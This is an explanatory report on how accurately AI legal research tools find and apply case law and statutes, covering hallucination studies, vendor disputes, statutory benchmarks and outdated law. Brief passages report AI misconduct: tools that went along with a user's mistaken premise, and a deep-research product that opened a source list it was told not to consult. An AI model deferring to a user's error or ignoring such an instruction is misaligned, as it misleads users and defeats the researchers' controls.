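Magesh and colleagues assigned one or more causes to each hallucinated answer. Multiplying each cause's share of a tool's hallucinations by that tool's hallucination rate shows how often the cause led to a hallucination across the whole test.

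| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI: share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI: share of all questions | Westlaw: share of hallucinated answers | Westlaw: share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search failed to find the best sources | 47% | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Model reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 5% | 61% | 20% |
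| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Poor searches and inapplicable sources led to hallucinations about equally often in Westlaw and LexisNexis. Nearly all of the difference in their hallucination rates comes from reasoning errors, which affected 20% of Westlaw's answers and 5% of LexisNexis's. The researchers had to infer the causes without seeing inside the tools, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the size of the gap suggests that a better search engine would not have fixed most of Westlaw's errors.

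### The vendors' objections and the second test

For the first version of the study, from May 2024, the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the company's objection that Practical Law is not meant for researching cases and statutes. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw's tool the question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, and it corrected the mistake that Ask Practical Law AI had accepted.

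The objection was fair, and Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones. Meanwhile, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis had advertised a result from the study's first version, in which Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time, compared with 42% for the Westlaw tool.

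LexisNexis objected to the researchers' definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that they had taken "a wider position" than the company, and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate. LexisNexis had not published that analysis, so outsiders could not compare the two rates. Even large customers struggle to measure these tools. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work.

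A similar dispute surrounds a claim by Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". In the full interview, Dahn was talking about made-up case names and statutes, and the Stanford test does not refute that narrower claim. None of the sixteen hallucinated answers that Magesh and colleagues print from Lexis+ AI and Westlaw cites an invented case, although one describes an invented paragraph in the bankruptcy rules. But they mention another writer's report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year began. Retrieval had probably made invented cases rare in these tools, but advertising that promised freedom from hallucinations led customers to expect much more.

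Pfeifer also pointed out that LexisNexis had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the test. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, and people still quote its rates, but those rates are for the products as they were in spring 2024.

### Newer tools, and people who use them

The next large public comparison, Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research, left out the tools that Magesh and colleagues had tested. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex, another large legal database company, withdrew its tool before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI tested three smaller legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT, which could search the web. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers answered the same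 questions without generative AI, and other lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. The more widely quoted 69% is the lawyers' overall score, which also covers the quality of sources and presentation.

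Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with the right conclusion but minor errors or omissions got two. A tool could therefore get an accuracy score of 80% with 80 perfect answers out of 100 and 20 worthless ones, or with 40 perfect answers and 60 that earned two points each, in which case 60% of its answers would be flawed. The scores don't support the conclusion in LLRX's overview that roughly one answer in five contains errors, and they can't be compared with the Stanford rates. They also don't mean that the lawyers were wrong more often than the AI products. The lawyers wrote shorter answers that left out parts of the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros.

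ChatGPT matched the legal tools on accuracy but scored 6 points lower on the quality of its sources. Its sources scored higher than theirs only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because the legal tools tend to search only their own databases. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Colorado had repealed its requirement effective July 1, 2025, and Vals AI collected the answers in the first three weeks of that month. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force but cited only an article. None of the legal tools mentioned Colorado, and none found all of the relevant states.

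Every tool except ChatGPT also scored much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The larger vendors sell separate tools for surveys of all fifty states, but those tools have documented errors too.

Retrieval can also fail with a warning, as in eight cases where ChatGPT responded that it could not find the right documents. It often answered from memory anyway and sometimes earned partial credit. A user who skips the warning would not notice that the answer isn't based on retrieved documents.

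The report probably makes the industry look somewhat better than it is. Vendors could withdraw after taking part, which removes disappointing results, and Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one participant. The questions also specified which jurisdiction's law to search, so the tools avoided one common cause of bad searches.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a person works with the tool and can correct it, which neither Vals AI nor Magesh and colleagues did. They ran a randomized trial with 127 law students, using tools from late 2024. The students completed six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with vLex's retrieval tool, Vincent AI, and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers (Michigan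 Law, 2025).

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of students' work on four of the six assignments, mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports only mixed evidence that either tool improved accuracy. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations in total, compared with 3 in work done with Vincent AI and about as many in work done without AI.

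The counts favor retrieval, but they are small. If both tools were equally likely to cause a hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur about 6% of the time. The tools also differed in more than retrieval, since Vincent AI supplies ready-made prompts and o1-preview reasons at greater length. Even 11 hallucinations in about 250 assignments is a far lower rate than those in the Stanford test. One likely reason is that the students could fix or drop a bad answer before handing in their work. The assignments also differed from the Stanford test, and some may have needed few citations.

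### When the model already has the right document

Even after a perfect search, the model still has to read what it found. *When Citations Mislead?* tests this step alone, with newer models than the other studies. Seven models received the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, one at a time, each with a one-line description of the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The model had to decide whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it, or did neither. The 3,396 descriptions were synthetic, and many contained a planted error, such as a reversed outcome or a holding attributed to the dissent.

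The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the descriptions correctly. Across all seven models, only 4.3% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted were classified as supported, compared with 15.4% of those that had no basis in the decision. Llama 3.3, an older model, classified 49% of the descriptions with no basis as supported. The models were worst at noticing precedents that sounded relevant but that the decision never mentions.

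The models sometimes filled a gap in the text with information from their training. In one decision, the court upheld a conviction under section 600 of New York's traffic law without describing the offense. Models often accepted the description "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is accurate but does not appear in the decision. Many lawyers would accept it too, so some of the 15.4% reflects strict marking. Filling gaps this way is riskier when that information is wrong or out of date.

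These figures come from models checking sentences, not writing them, so they are not error rates for research tools. They do suggest that a second model could usefully compare each sentence of an answer with the full text of the cited case. This check would have had a good chance of catching the error about *Byrd v. State*, since the decision contradicts the answer. It would not have caught the exception that Westlaw's tool took from the Missouri appeals court, even with the citation attached, because that decision supports the sentence. Only a citator or the later ruling shows that the rule is no longer law.

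## Statutes: unemployment insurance law in fifty states

A laid-off worker who was overpaid unemployment benefits needs to know whether state law lets the agency waive the debt. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI tools find and read such statutes, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The states run this insurance under a common federal framework, so their laws cover the same subjects in different ways. Westlaw's tool for fifty-state surveys answered 58% of the questions correctly, and LexisNexis's answered 64%. STARA, a research tool from Stanford University, answered 83% correctly, or 92% after the researchers corrected the reference answers.

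### Why statutes are harder to search than cases

A court decision usually sets out the facts, the legal question and the answer in one document. A statute may spread the answer over several provisions, and the deciding provision may share few words with the question. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, give an example from South Korea. Someone asked the national fire agency whether an open-air corridor counts toward the floor area used to decide if a floor is "windowless", a classification that can make sprinklers compulsory. A decree on fire-fighting equipment defines a windowless floor, but it refers to a separate decree on buildings for how to measure floor area, and that rule is written in terms of walls and columns. A search for the words in the question finds the equipment decree and easily misses the buildings decree.

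Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions of this kind with the agency's official answers. The best ordinary search engine they tried returned only 54% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. Following the citations in those results helped only a little, raising that share to 55% and a weaker engine's share from 49% to 53%. They also report that models with extra training in the field were more likely to hallucinate when the key provision was missing.

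*Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) points out that a provision can refer to another without citing it, by using its legal term, and that one word can decide the outcome. Other provisions are not complete sentences. One item in a US law on development finance begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved", and only the section's opening words show that it belongs to a list of things the president must report to Congress. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that such a fragment can suggest a rule that doesn't exist.

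Exceptions cause similar trouble. One question in Afane and colleagues' test is whether Utah waives repayment of overpaid benefits when the agency made the mistake. The answer is no, because a subsection of Utah's code requires people to repay regardless of fault. Another subsection stops the agency from recovering its attorney fees when the mistake was its own, which can look like a waiver.

Showing that a state has no such rule is also much harder than showing that it has one, because a single provision is enough for a "yes", while a "no" is reliable only if the search was thorough. A search engine set to return the five closest passages will return five even for a state with no rule on the subject, and the model then has to recognize that none of them answers the question.

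### From the attorneys' tables to LaborBench

Every year the US Department of Labor publishes a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen attorneys spend roughly six months reading statutes and regulations to produce about 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into test questions called LaborBench. They wrote a question for each column of a table and repeated it for each state. One question is whether people can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

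Many of the tables list only the states that have a certain rule. One lists the states that define "employer" differently from federal law. Hariri and Ho turned it into yes-or-no questions by marking the listed states "yes" and all the others "no", so any state that the attorneys had overlooked became a "no" in the reference answers. In the preface to *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2005), the department told readers that the publication was not an official interpretation and that they should consult the state statute.

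Hariri and Ho tested five inexpensive models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with standard retrieval, which gave them the sections of the states' unemployment laws containing the five passages closest to each question. Retrieval raised average accuracy from 54% to 66%, mostly because the models overlooked fewer rules. They still often answered "yes" when the answer was no. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand and found that the right section had been retrieved 93% of the time, but the models cited it only 73% of the time.

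The models also misread simple wording. Colorado and the federal government both count a business as an employer if it employed someone on 20 days of the year, each in a different week. Gemini wrongly reported different thresholds, 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal government.

### How STARA reads a code

*What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant. STARA has a model examine, one by one, every provision that might be relevant, instead of relying on a handful of passages.

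Software splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units, records where each one sits in the hierarchy, and regroups them into chunks of about 1,000 words. To make each chunk understandable, it then adds the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later passages that modify it. The fragment about cost savings, for instance, comes with the sentence about the president's report and the definition of the corporation it mentions.

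The user then describes which provisions count as relevant, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter removes provisions that are probably off topic. A model compares each remaining provision with the criteria, decides whether it qualifies, and gives its reasons.

Surani and colleagues measured what these steps add by having STARA look for federal crimes. With only the raw text and basic instructions, 58% of the provisions the model flagged actually defined crimes. Better instructions raised the share to 76%, adding the opening words and later passages raised it to 96%, and adding headings, definitions and cross-references raised it to 98%.

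Afane and colleagues report that STARA takes about 20 minutes per state to answer a batch of five questions, or nearly 17 hours for all fifty states run one after another. Westlaw and LexisNexis advertise surveys that take only minutes.

### The scores and two doubtful baselines

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a tool answers correctly. In a survey of state law, *precision* is the share of the tool's "yes" answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of the true "yes" answers that the tool finds. F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as in the tests of citation checkers. Afane and colleagues report these scores:

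| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Standard retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, corrected reference answers | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI found 91% of the rules, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so a lawyer could use it to list candidates but would have to check each one. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules, so its failure to find a rule in a state is weak evidence that the state doesn't have one.

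The table labels its figures for standard retrieval as those of the best system that Hariri and Ho tested, but they match the average across systems. The most accurate combination of search engine and model reached 71.6%, and a different combination had the highest F1, 69.1%. STARA therefore beat the best standard retrieval by about 11 points of accuracy, not the 17 that the table implies. The abstract of Afane and colleagues' paper gives a third accuracy figure for standard retrieval, 70%.

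The reported F1 for always answering "yes" is also doubtful. It is 67% in the table and 73% in the paper's text, but other numbers in the paper imply a lower figure. STARA gave 181 wrong "yes" answers. Its precision was 76%, so these were 24% of its "yes" answers, which means it gave about 754 in all and about 573 were right. Its recall was 87%, so the correct answer was "yes" for about 660 of the 1,647 questions, or 40%. Westlaw's scores lead to nearly the same total. A tool that always answered "yes" would then have a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%.

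This changes one of the paper's conclusions. Afane and colleagues write that both commercial tools scored below the baseline on F1, but Westlaw's 64% is above the baseline's 57%. Westlaw looks worse on accuracy, where its 58% is slightly below the roughly 60% that a tool would get by always answering "no."

The balance of "yes" and "no" answers also matters in other tests of this kind. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) turns a database of eviction laws into yes-or-no questions, partly by splitting each five-option question into five, one for each option. If only one option is right, a model that always answers "no" would score 80% on those questions.

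### Food-stamp debts and self-employment programs

People who receive too much in food stamps owe the excess. One LaborBench question is whether a state may deduct this debt from unemployment benefits. Alabama may, and STARA cited the section that allows it, but Lexis+ AI left Alabama out of its answer.

Alaska may not deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but Westlaw AI answered that it could if the two agencies agreed. The four provisions it cited are real, but none authorizes the deduction. They deal with child support, agreements with other governments, overpaid unemployment benefits, and the collection of food-stamp debts within the food-stamp program.

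Across the states, Westlaw AI gave 21 "yes" answers to this question that the Labor Department's tables did not support, and only one was right. STARA gave two such answers, for West Virginia and Michigan. It was right about West Virginia, whose law the attorneys had missed, but wrong about Michigan, where the section it cited only lets agencies share information about food stamps. Lexis+ AI listed just three states. Afane and colleagues counted all three as correct, although for New Hampshire Lexis+ AI described a self-employment program and noted that the statute does not explicitly address food-stamp debts.

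Another question was which states let people keep their unemployment benefits while they start a business, or have laws that would allow it. The attorneys listed ten. STARA found nine of those and five more. Of the five, Maryland and Vermont had active programs, and California and Washington had laws that permitted one. The fifth was Minnesota, whose CLIMB program covers people in entrepreneurial training. Afane and colleagues counted it because it works the same way, which is reasonable, but a stricter reader might exclude it. Lexis+ AI found six of the original ten and two of the extra five. Westlaw AI named 14 states outside the attorneys' list, and 11 of them were wrong.

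Some of Westlaw AI's answers contained invented details. When asked whether employers in Tennessee can make voluntary payments to lower their unemployment tax rate, it gave a 120-day deadline and a rule against refunds, neither of which appears in the section it cited.

Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how the researchers ran the survey. They asked it the same 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all states and once for three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven.

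### When the reference answers are wrong

Because of West Virginia and the five extra self-employment states, Afane and colleagues checked the statutes behind all 181 of STARA's "yes" answers that had been counted as wrong. In 135 cases, STARA was right and the attorneys had missed the provision. In the other 46, STARA had misread the law 44 times and cited another state's law twice. Many of the 44 misreadings involved rules that no longer apply but remain in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000.

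The omissions affect people such as laid-off workers who owe the agency money. For example, the tables list financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving an overpayment, but the statute also allows a waiver when the person was not at fault and repayment would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. The tables omitted the most rules for Michigan, nine across 31 questions.

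The claim that trained attorneys missed this much is believable, since anyone can look up the provisions. At least 8% of the reference answers in the unemployment test were therefore wrong, and the corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Surani and colleagues also tested people on a smaller task, finding the bodies that San Francisco's laws establish, such as boards and commissions. In about two hours, two city employees found 60% and 86% of the bodies already known in one part of the city's laws.

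But STARA's 92% is not comparable with Westlaw's 58% or Lexis+ AI's 64%, because the researchers corrected the reference answers only where STARA disagreed with them and did not rescore the other tools. They say Westlaw AI's 596 apparent false positives were too many to check. Rescoring with the corrected answers could raise or lower the other scores. If Westlaw AI had answered "yes" in all 135 corrected cases, its accuracy would rise by 8 points, to about 66%. Lexis+ AI usually answers "no", and if it had done so in all 135, its accuracy would fall to about 56%. Checking Westlaw AI's disputed answers might reveal more omissions in the reference answers, though in a sample of three question types only 5 of 47 were correct. STARA would almost certainly stay well ahead after rescoring.

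A bigger worry is that the checking may have been biased. Daniel Ho of Stanford is an author of the LaborBench paper, the STARA paper and the comparison, and the researchers who judged the disputed answers knew that they came from STARA. They also checked only disagreements, so where STARA and the attorneys both missed a rule, STARA's "no" still counts as correct, which makes 92% somewhat too high. However, the attorneys counted rules found in regulations while STARA searched only statutes, so some of its misses result from that narrower search. An outside team could settle most of these questions by rechecking a random sample of all the answers, including those that were not disputed.

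The tools also received different versions of the questions, because Westlaw AI limits each one to 300 characters. For a question about farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters explaining what counts as farm labor and what counts as a real difference from federal law, while Westlaw AI received a short summary. Customers face the same limit, so Westlaw AI's 58% is a fair measure of the product as sold, but it also depends on how well the researchers shortened the questions.

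Afane and colleagues may have misgraded at least one set of answers. They write that the questions themselves were the same for every tool. But in one of the two sets of prompts they print, the prompt for STARA and Lexis+ AI is about whether a state has unemployment rules on alcohol and drugs, while the prompt for Westlaw AI is about whether a state looks beyond a person's last employer in cases of gross misconduct. Unless this is a printing mistake, they graded Westlaw AI's answers to one question against the reference answers for another.

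### Counting federal crimes

Surani and colleagues had already tried STARA on the question of how many federal crimes there are. The Justice Department set out to count them in 1982, but after two years it could only estimate that there were about 3,000. The best list Surani and colleagues could find was made in 2019 by researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, two US policy organizations, who searched the US Code for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". It contains 1,469 provisions.

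STARA found 99.8% of these and 514 more. Surani and colleagues checked 50 of its results by hand and judged 49 (98%) correct. With a sample that small, the true precision could be as low as about 89%. The true recall may also be below 99.8%, because both STARA and the 2019 researchers used keywords and could have missed the same unusually worded crimes.

The comparison included Westlaw AI and the "deep research" products of OpenAI and Google, which search the web on their own and write long reports. The researchers asked each product for every federal criminal statute and told the web-based products not to look at the 2019 list. They ran each product three times and kept the run that found the most statutes. OpenAI's product sometimes opened the list anyway, so the researchers excluded those runs.

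| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88% | 4.4% |
| Westlaw AI | 113 | 41.5% | 7.2% |

According to the paper's text, STARA found 17 times as many provisions as the best competitor. The table shows about 7 times as many, as does the Surani and colleagues project page. The figure of 17 is the ratio to Westlaw AI.

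Although it is attached to a legal database, Westlaw AI also listed 121 provisions of the US Code that do not exist, more than the 113 it found. These numbers are consistent if the 113 counts only provisions that do define crimes. A precision of 41.5% would then mean that it listed about 272 provisions, of which 121 were invented and about 38 existed but did not define crimes.

Deep research products summarize a limited number of sources, which suits a question like "how does federal law punish mail fraud?" much better than a request for a complete list. About 88% or 89% of what they listed was correct, so a reader could not tell from the reports alone that they omitted over 85% of the known crimes.

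These were products from about the beginning of 2025. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for newer models. It tested thirteen models, released between February and June 2026, as agents that could search the web and CourtListener. The 413 questions came from practicing US attorneys, and 288 of them involve interpreting a statute. An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the attorneys' checklist and all its sources were valid. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of checklist items.

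The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions with tools and 8.7% without them. With tools, it earned 85% of the available points, so most of its failed answers were largely right but lacked something the attorneys considered essential. The average pass rate across all thirteen models was about 27%, and the rate on questions about statutes was similar. The average fell to 20% on questions that required combining several authorities or resolving conflicts between them. Models that searched more were not more reliable. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question on average, four times as often as Opus 4.8, and passed on 15.5%.

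## Amended law: Thai court decisions and the text in force

Many of STARA's misreadings involved rules that had expired but remained in the state codes. A current code can also cause the reverse error, when someone asks about a past event and the rule has since changed. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court decided a case about a woman who had died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed the old-age lump sum the woman had earned in the Social Security Fund, and a labor court held that the money belonged to the estate and passed to the sister. The Supreme Court disagreed because Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act named the relatives who could receive the lump sum, and siblings were not among them. A later amendment added a paragraph that gives the money to full siblings first when none of those relatives exists.

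*NitiBench+*, a Thai test from November 2026, includes a case about whether a sister has a claim under section 77 quater. A model given the section as it stood in 2014 correctly answered that she had no claim. Given the current text, the same model answered that she was first in line. Both answers rely on section 77 quater, so checking only the section number would not catch the error. The test's diagram dates the two texts 1999 and 2015, while its data file lists the older version as in force from October 2002 to October 2015 and the current one from October 2023. By either set of dates, the older text applied in 2014.

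### How fast laws and answers go out of date

The researchers, from the Thai company VISAI AI and the institute VISTEC, examined 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts. They compared each cited section as it stood on the day of the decision with its text on September 1, 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the court cited at least one section that lawmakers have since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialized appeals court whose decisions start in 2016. Even among cases from the 2010s, half cited a section that lawmakers rewrote within five years.

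The 50.7% includes every decision in which at least one cited provision has changed, even if the amendment only updated the wording, so it is not the share of cases that would come out differently today.

Tax law changes especially often. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 versions for each article of France's main tax code, and 94 versions of the article on tax-exempt income. Article 219 sets the standard corporate tax rate, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, so the same citation is correct for five different rates.

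A reform can also renumber a rule without changing it. In 2016, France moved the rule that contracts are binding from article 1134 of its Civil Code to article 1103. According to *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), French court decisions from 2023 to 2025 may cite either number, depending on when the parties made the contract. A checker that rejected every old number would therefore reject some correct citations.

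Published answers to legal questions can become outdated when the law changes. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) traces the citations in 78,361 answers to legal questions in Vietnam and finds that 36% of the answers cite at least one law that is no longer in force. The share is 16% even among answers published in 2026. Most of these answers were right when they were published. 23,803 answers cite a law that was in force at the time and has since been replaced, and 8,116 cite a law that had already lapsed.

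The reference answers in tests become outdated too. The researchers' earlier test, NitiBench, used the text of Thai statutes as of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in its 3,729 questions on the Civil and Commercial Code no longer matched the current text. One of the changed sections sets the minimum age for marriage. The share is small, but readers can't tell from a model's score that some citations are outdated, and a model could lose credit for giving the new rule. The EU's 2026 amendment of its AI Act creates the same risk for older questions about that law.

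The researchers also audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some reference answers cite statutes, but only 10 give a date for every question and only 9 record which version of a statute the answer relies on. At least three of the 53, two Chinese and one German, all from 2026, do grade models on the version, although the researchers conclude that none does. Most of the older benchmarks can't distinguish a model that applies the right version from one that cites the right section but applies the wrong text.

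### The same case with two texts

To measure how much the wrong version of a law harms models' answers, the researchers gave 1,670 Thai cases in 17 areas of law to thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received the facts, the questions, the date of the decision, and the sections on which the court had relied. One run used the text in force on the day of the decision. Another used the current text, with no text for sections that had since been repealed.

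Three judging models graded each answer from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thailand's bar association uses for essay exams, and the answer's score is the median of the three grades. An answer with the wrong outcome earns at most 4 points. Good reasoning with the right outcome earns 7 or 8. The table shows the average number of points the tested models lost when they read the current text instead of the text in force.

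| Change in the cited law since the decision | Cases | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The 0.25 is the average of the two kinds of amendment. One wording change is in the section on divorce, which used to split marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now splits it between "each spouse", so the answer to a question about two plots of land stays the same. A 1999 amendment to the Bankruptcy Act changed the rule by replacing a reference to "the two preceding sections" with one to section 115 alone. That ended the protection of good-faith buyers whose purchases a court revokes under section 114, and it changed the answer in a 1996 case. The models lost points on small edits that changed the rule but almost none on edits to the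 wording, even large ones.

The losses look modest on a 10-point scale, partly because the wrong text seldom changed the outcome. In the amended cases, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time when given the right text and 57.6% when given the current one. Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning. Scores also had less room to fall, since no model averaged more than 5.8 even with the right text. Stronger models generally lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the thirteen, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. The researchers expect the penalty to grow as models improve, because better models follow the text they receive more closely. That is plausible, but they did not run this comparison on the leading commercial models.

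A score based on section numbers barely reflects the problem. In cases where the rule had changed, the F1 score for citations fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the grade fell by 0.45 points.

Models recovered part of the loss when they searched a collection filtered to the decision date instead of the current code, gaining 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The filtered search still found the court's sections only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the current code, and models that rarely searched gained nothing.

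### How 33 models did with the right version

The researchers then ranked 33 models (13 proprietary and 20 open-weight) on 500 unpublished cases, always using the law in force on the decision date. The table shows a selection from the leaderboard of November 13, 2026. "Invented" is the share of cited sections that don't exist.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections | Invented, from memory | Invented, with search |
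|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.56 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 2.91 | 5.43 | 6.48 | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 53.0% | 6.7% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.90 | 23.8% | 23.8% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest with search, at 7.78, but its lead of 0.10 over Gemini 4 Carbon is weak evidence that it is better. Both models answered each case only once, and the scores of models that ran three times varied by up to 0.09 between runs. Older Claude models also selected the cases and prepared the questions, and one was a judge, which may favor Claude's way of answering.

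An average of 7.78 falls in the range that Thai bar examiners call good, but not every answer was good. Even when they were given the sections the court used, the proprietary models reached the court's outcome in only 72% to 92% of their answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model did with search. Part of its score may come from recalling the cases themselves, since the decisions are public. Search helped 27 of the 33 models. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 3.79 to 6.39 with search. The six models that did worse with search were all small, and four of them never used it.

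With search, all 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a proprietary model with extra training on legal material, invented 11.1% of its citations from memory, so legal training doesn't reliably prevent this. Across all the models, about 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

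With search, Claude Fable 5.1 found 88% of the sections the court had relied on, but only 39% of the sections it cited were among them. Many of the extra citations are probably harmless, because most came from the same acts as the court's sections. A reader who checks them all still has to read more than twice as many sections as the court relied on.

### Dated law in China, Germany and France

The Thai scores cannot be used as error rates for other countries, because a model's recall of a country's law depends on how much of that law is in its training corpus. Even within Thailand, the share of outdated citations differs widely between courts. In common-law countries, courts also change the rules by overruling earlier decisions, and a dated collection of statutes does not capture those changes. Researchers in China, Germany and France have found the same type of error using different methods.

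The Chinese work deals with which date to use, a question NitiBench+ mostly avoids. NitiBench+ uses the date of the decision, but courts often apply the law as it stood when the events took place. If lawmakers amended a section between the events and the ruling, the test may treat the wrong version as correct. For example, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes on January 1, 2021, but a court in 2023 may have to apply the older law to a guarantee from 2016.

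Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them under the old statutes. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named. If the court applied two provisions and the model named three, one of which matched, the score is 1 out of 4, or 25%.

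All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old law. Most errors came from applying the new code to a case that the old law governed. Yet the models could tell the two laws apart, getting 88% to 100% right on 50 questions that showed a provision and asked which law it came from.

A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applies to them retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. More reasoning without the reminder rarely helped. Users can easily add such a reminder to their questions, though a score of 50% is still poor.

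Models find it harder to recall which version of a law was in force than to recognize it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 60.6%. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on a certain date, the same model got 92.9% right.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a model write questions based on changes in German federal statutes. Legal experts kept 312 of the 697 questions. In one, a tenant objects by email to the end of a lease in February 2025. The objection is valid because, from January 1, the law no longer required a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, but an amendment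 that August allowed it.

The table shows how often models reached the right outcome. In the first two rows, the amendment came after the model's training cutoff. In the last column, software reads the date in the question and removes every version of the law not valid on that date before the model chooses which provisions to read.

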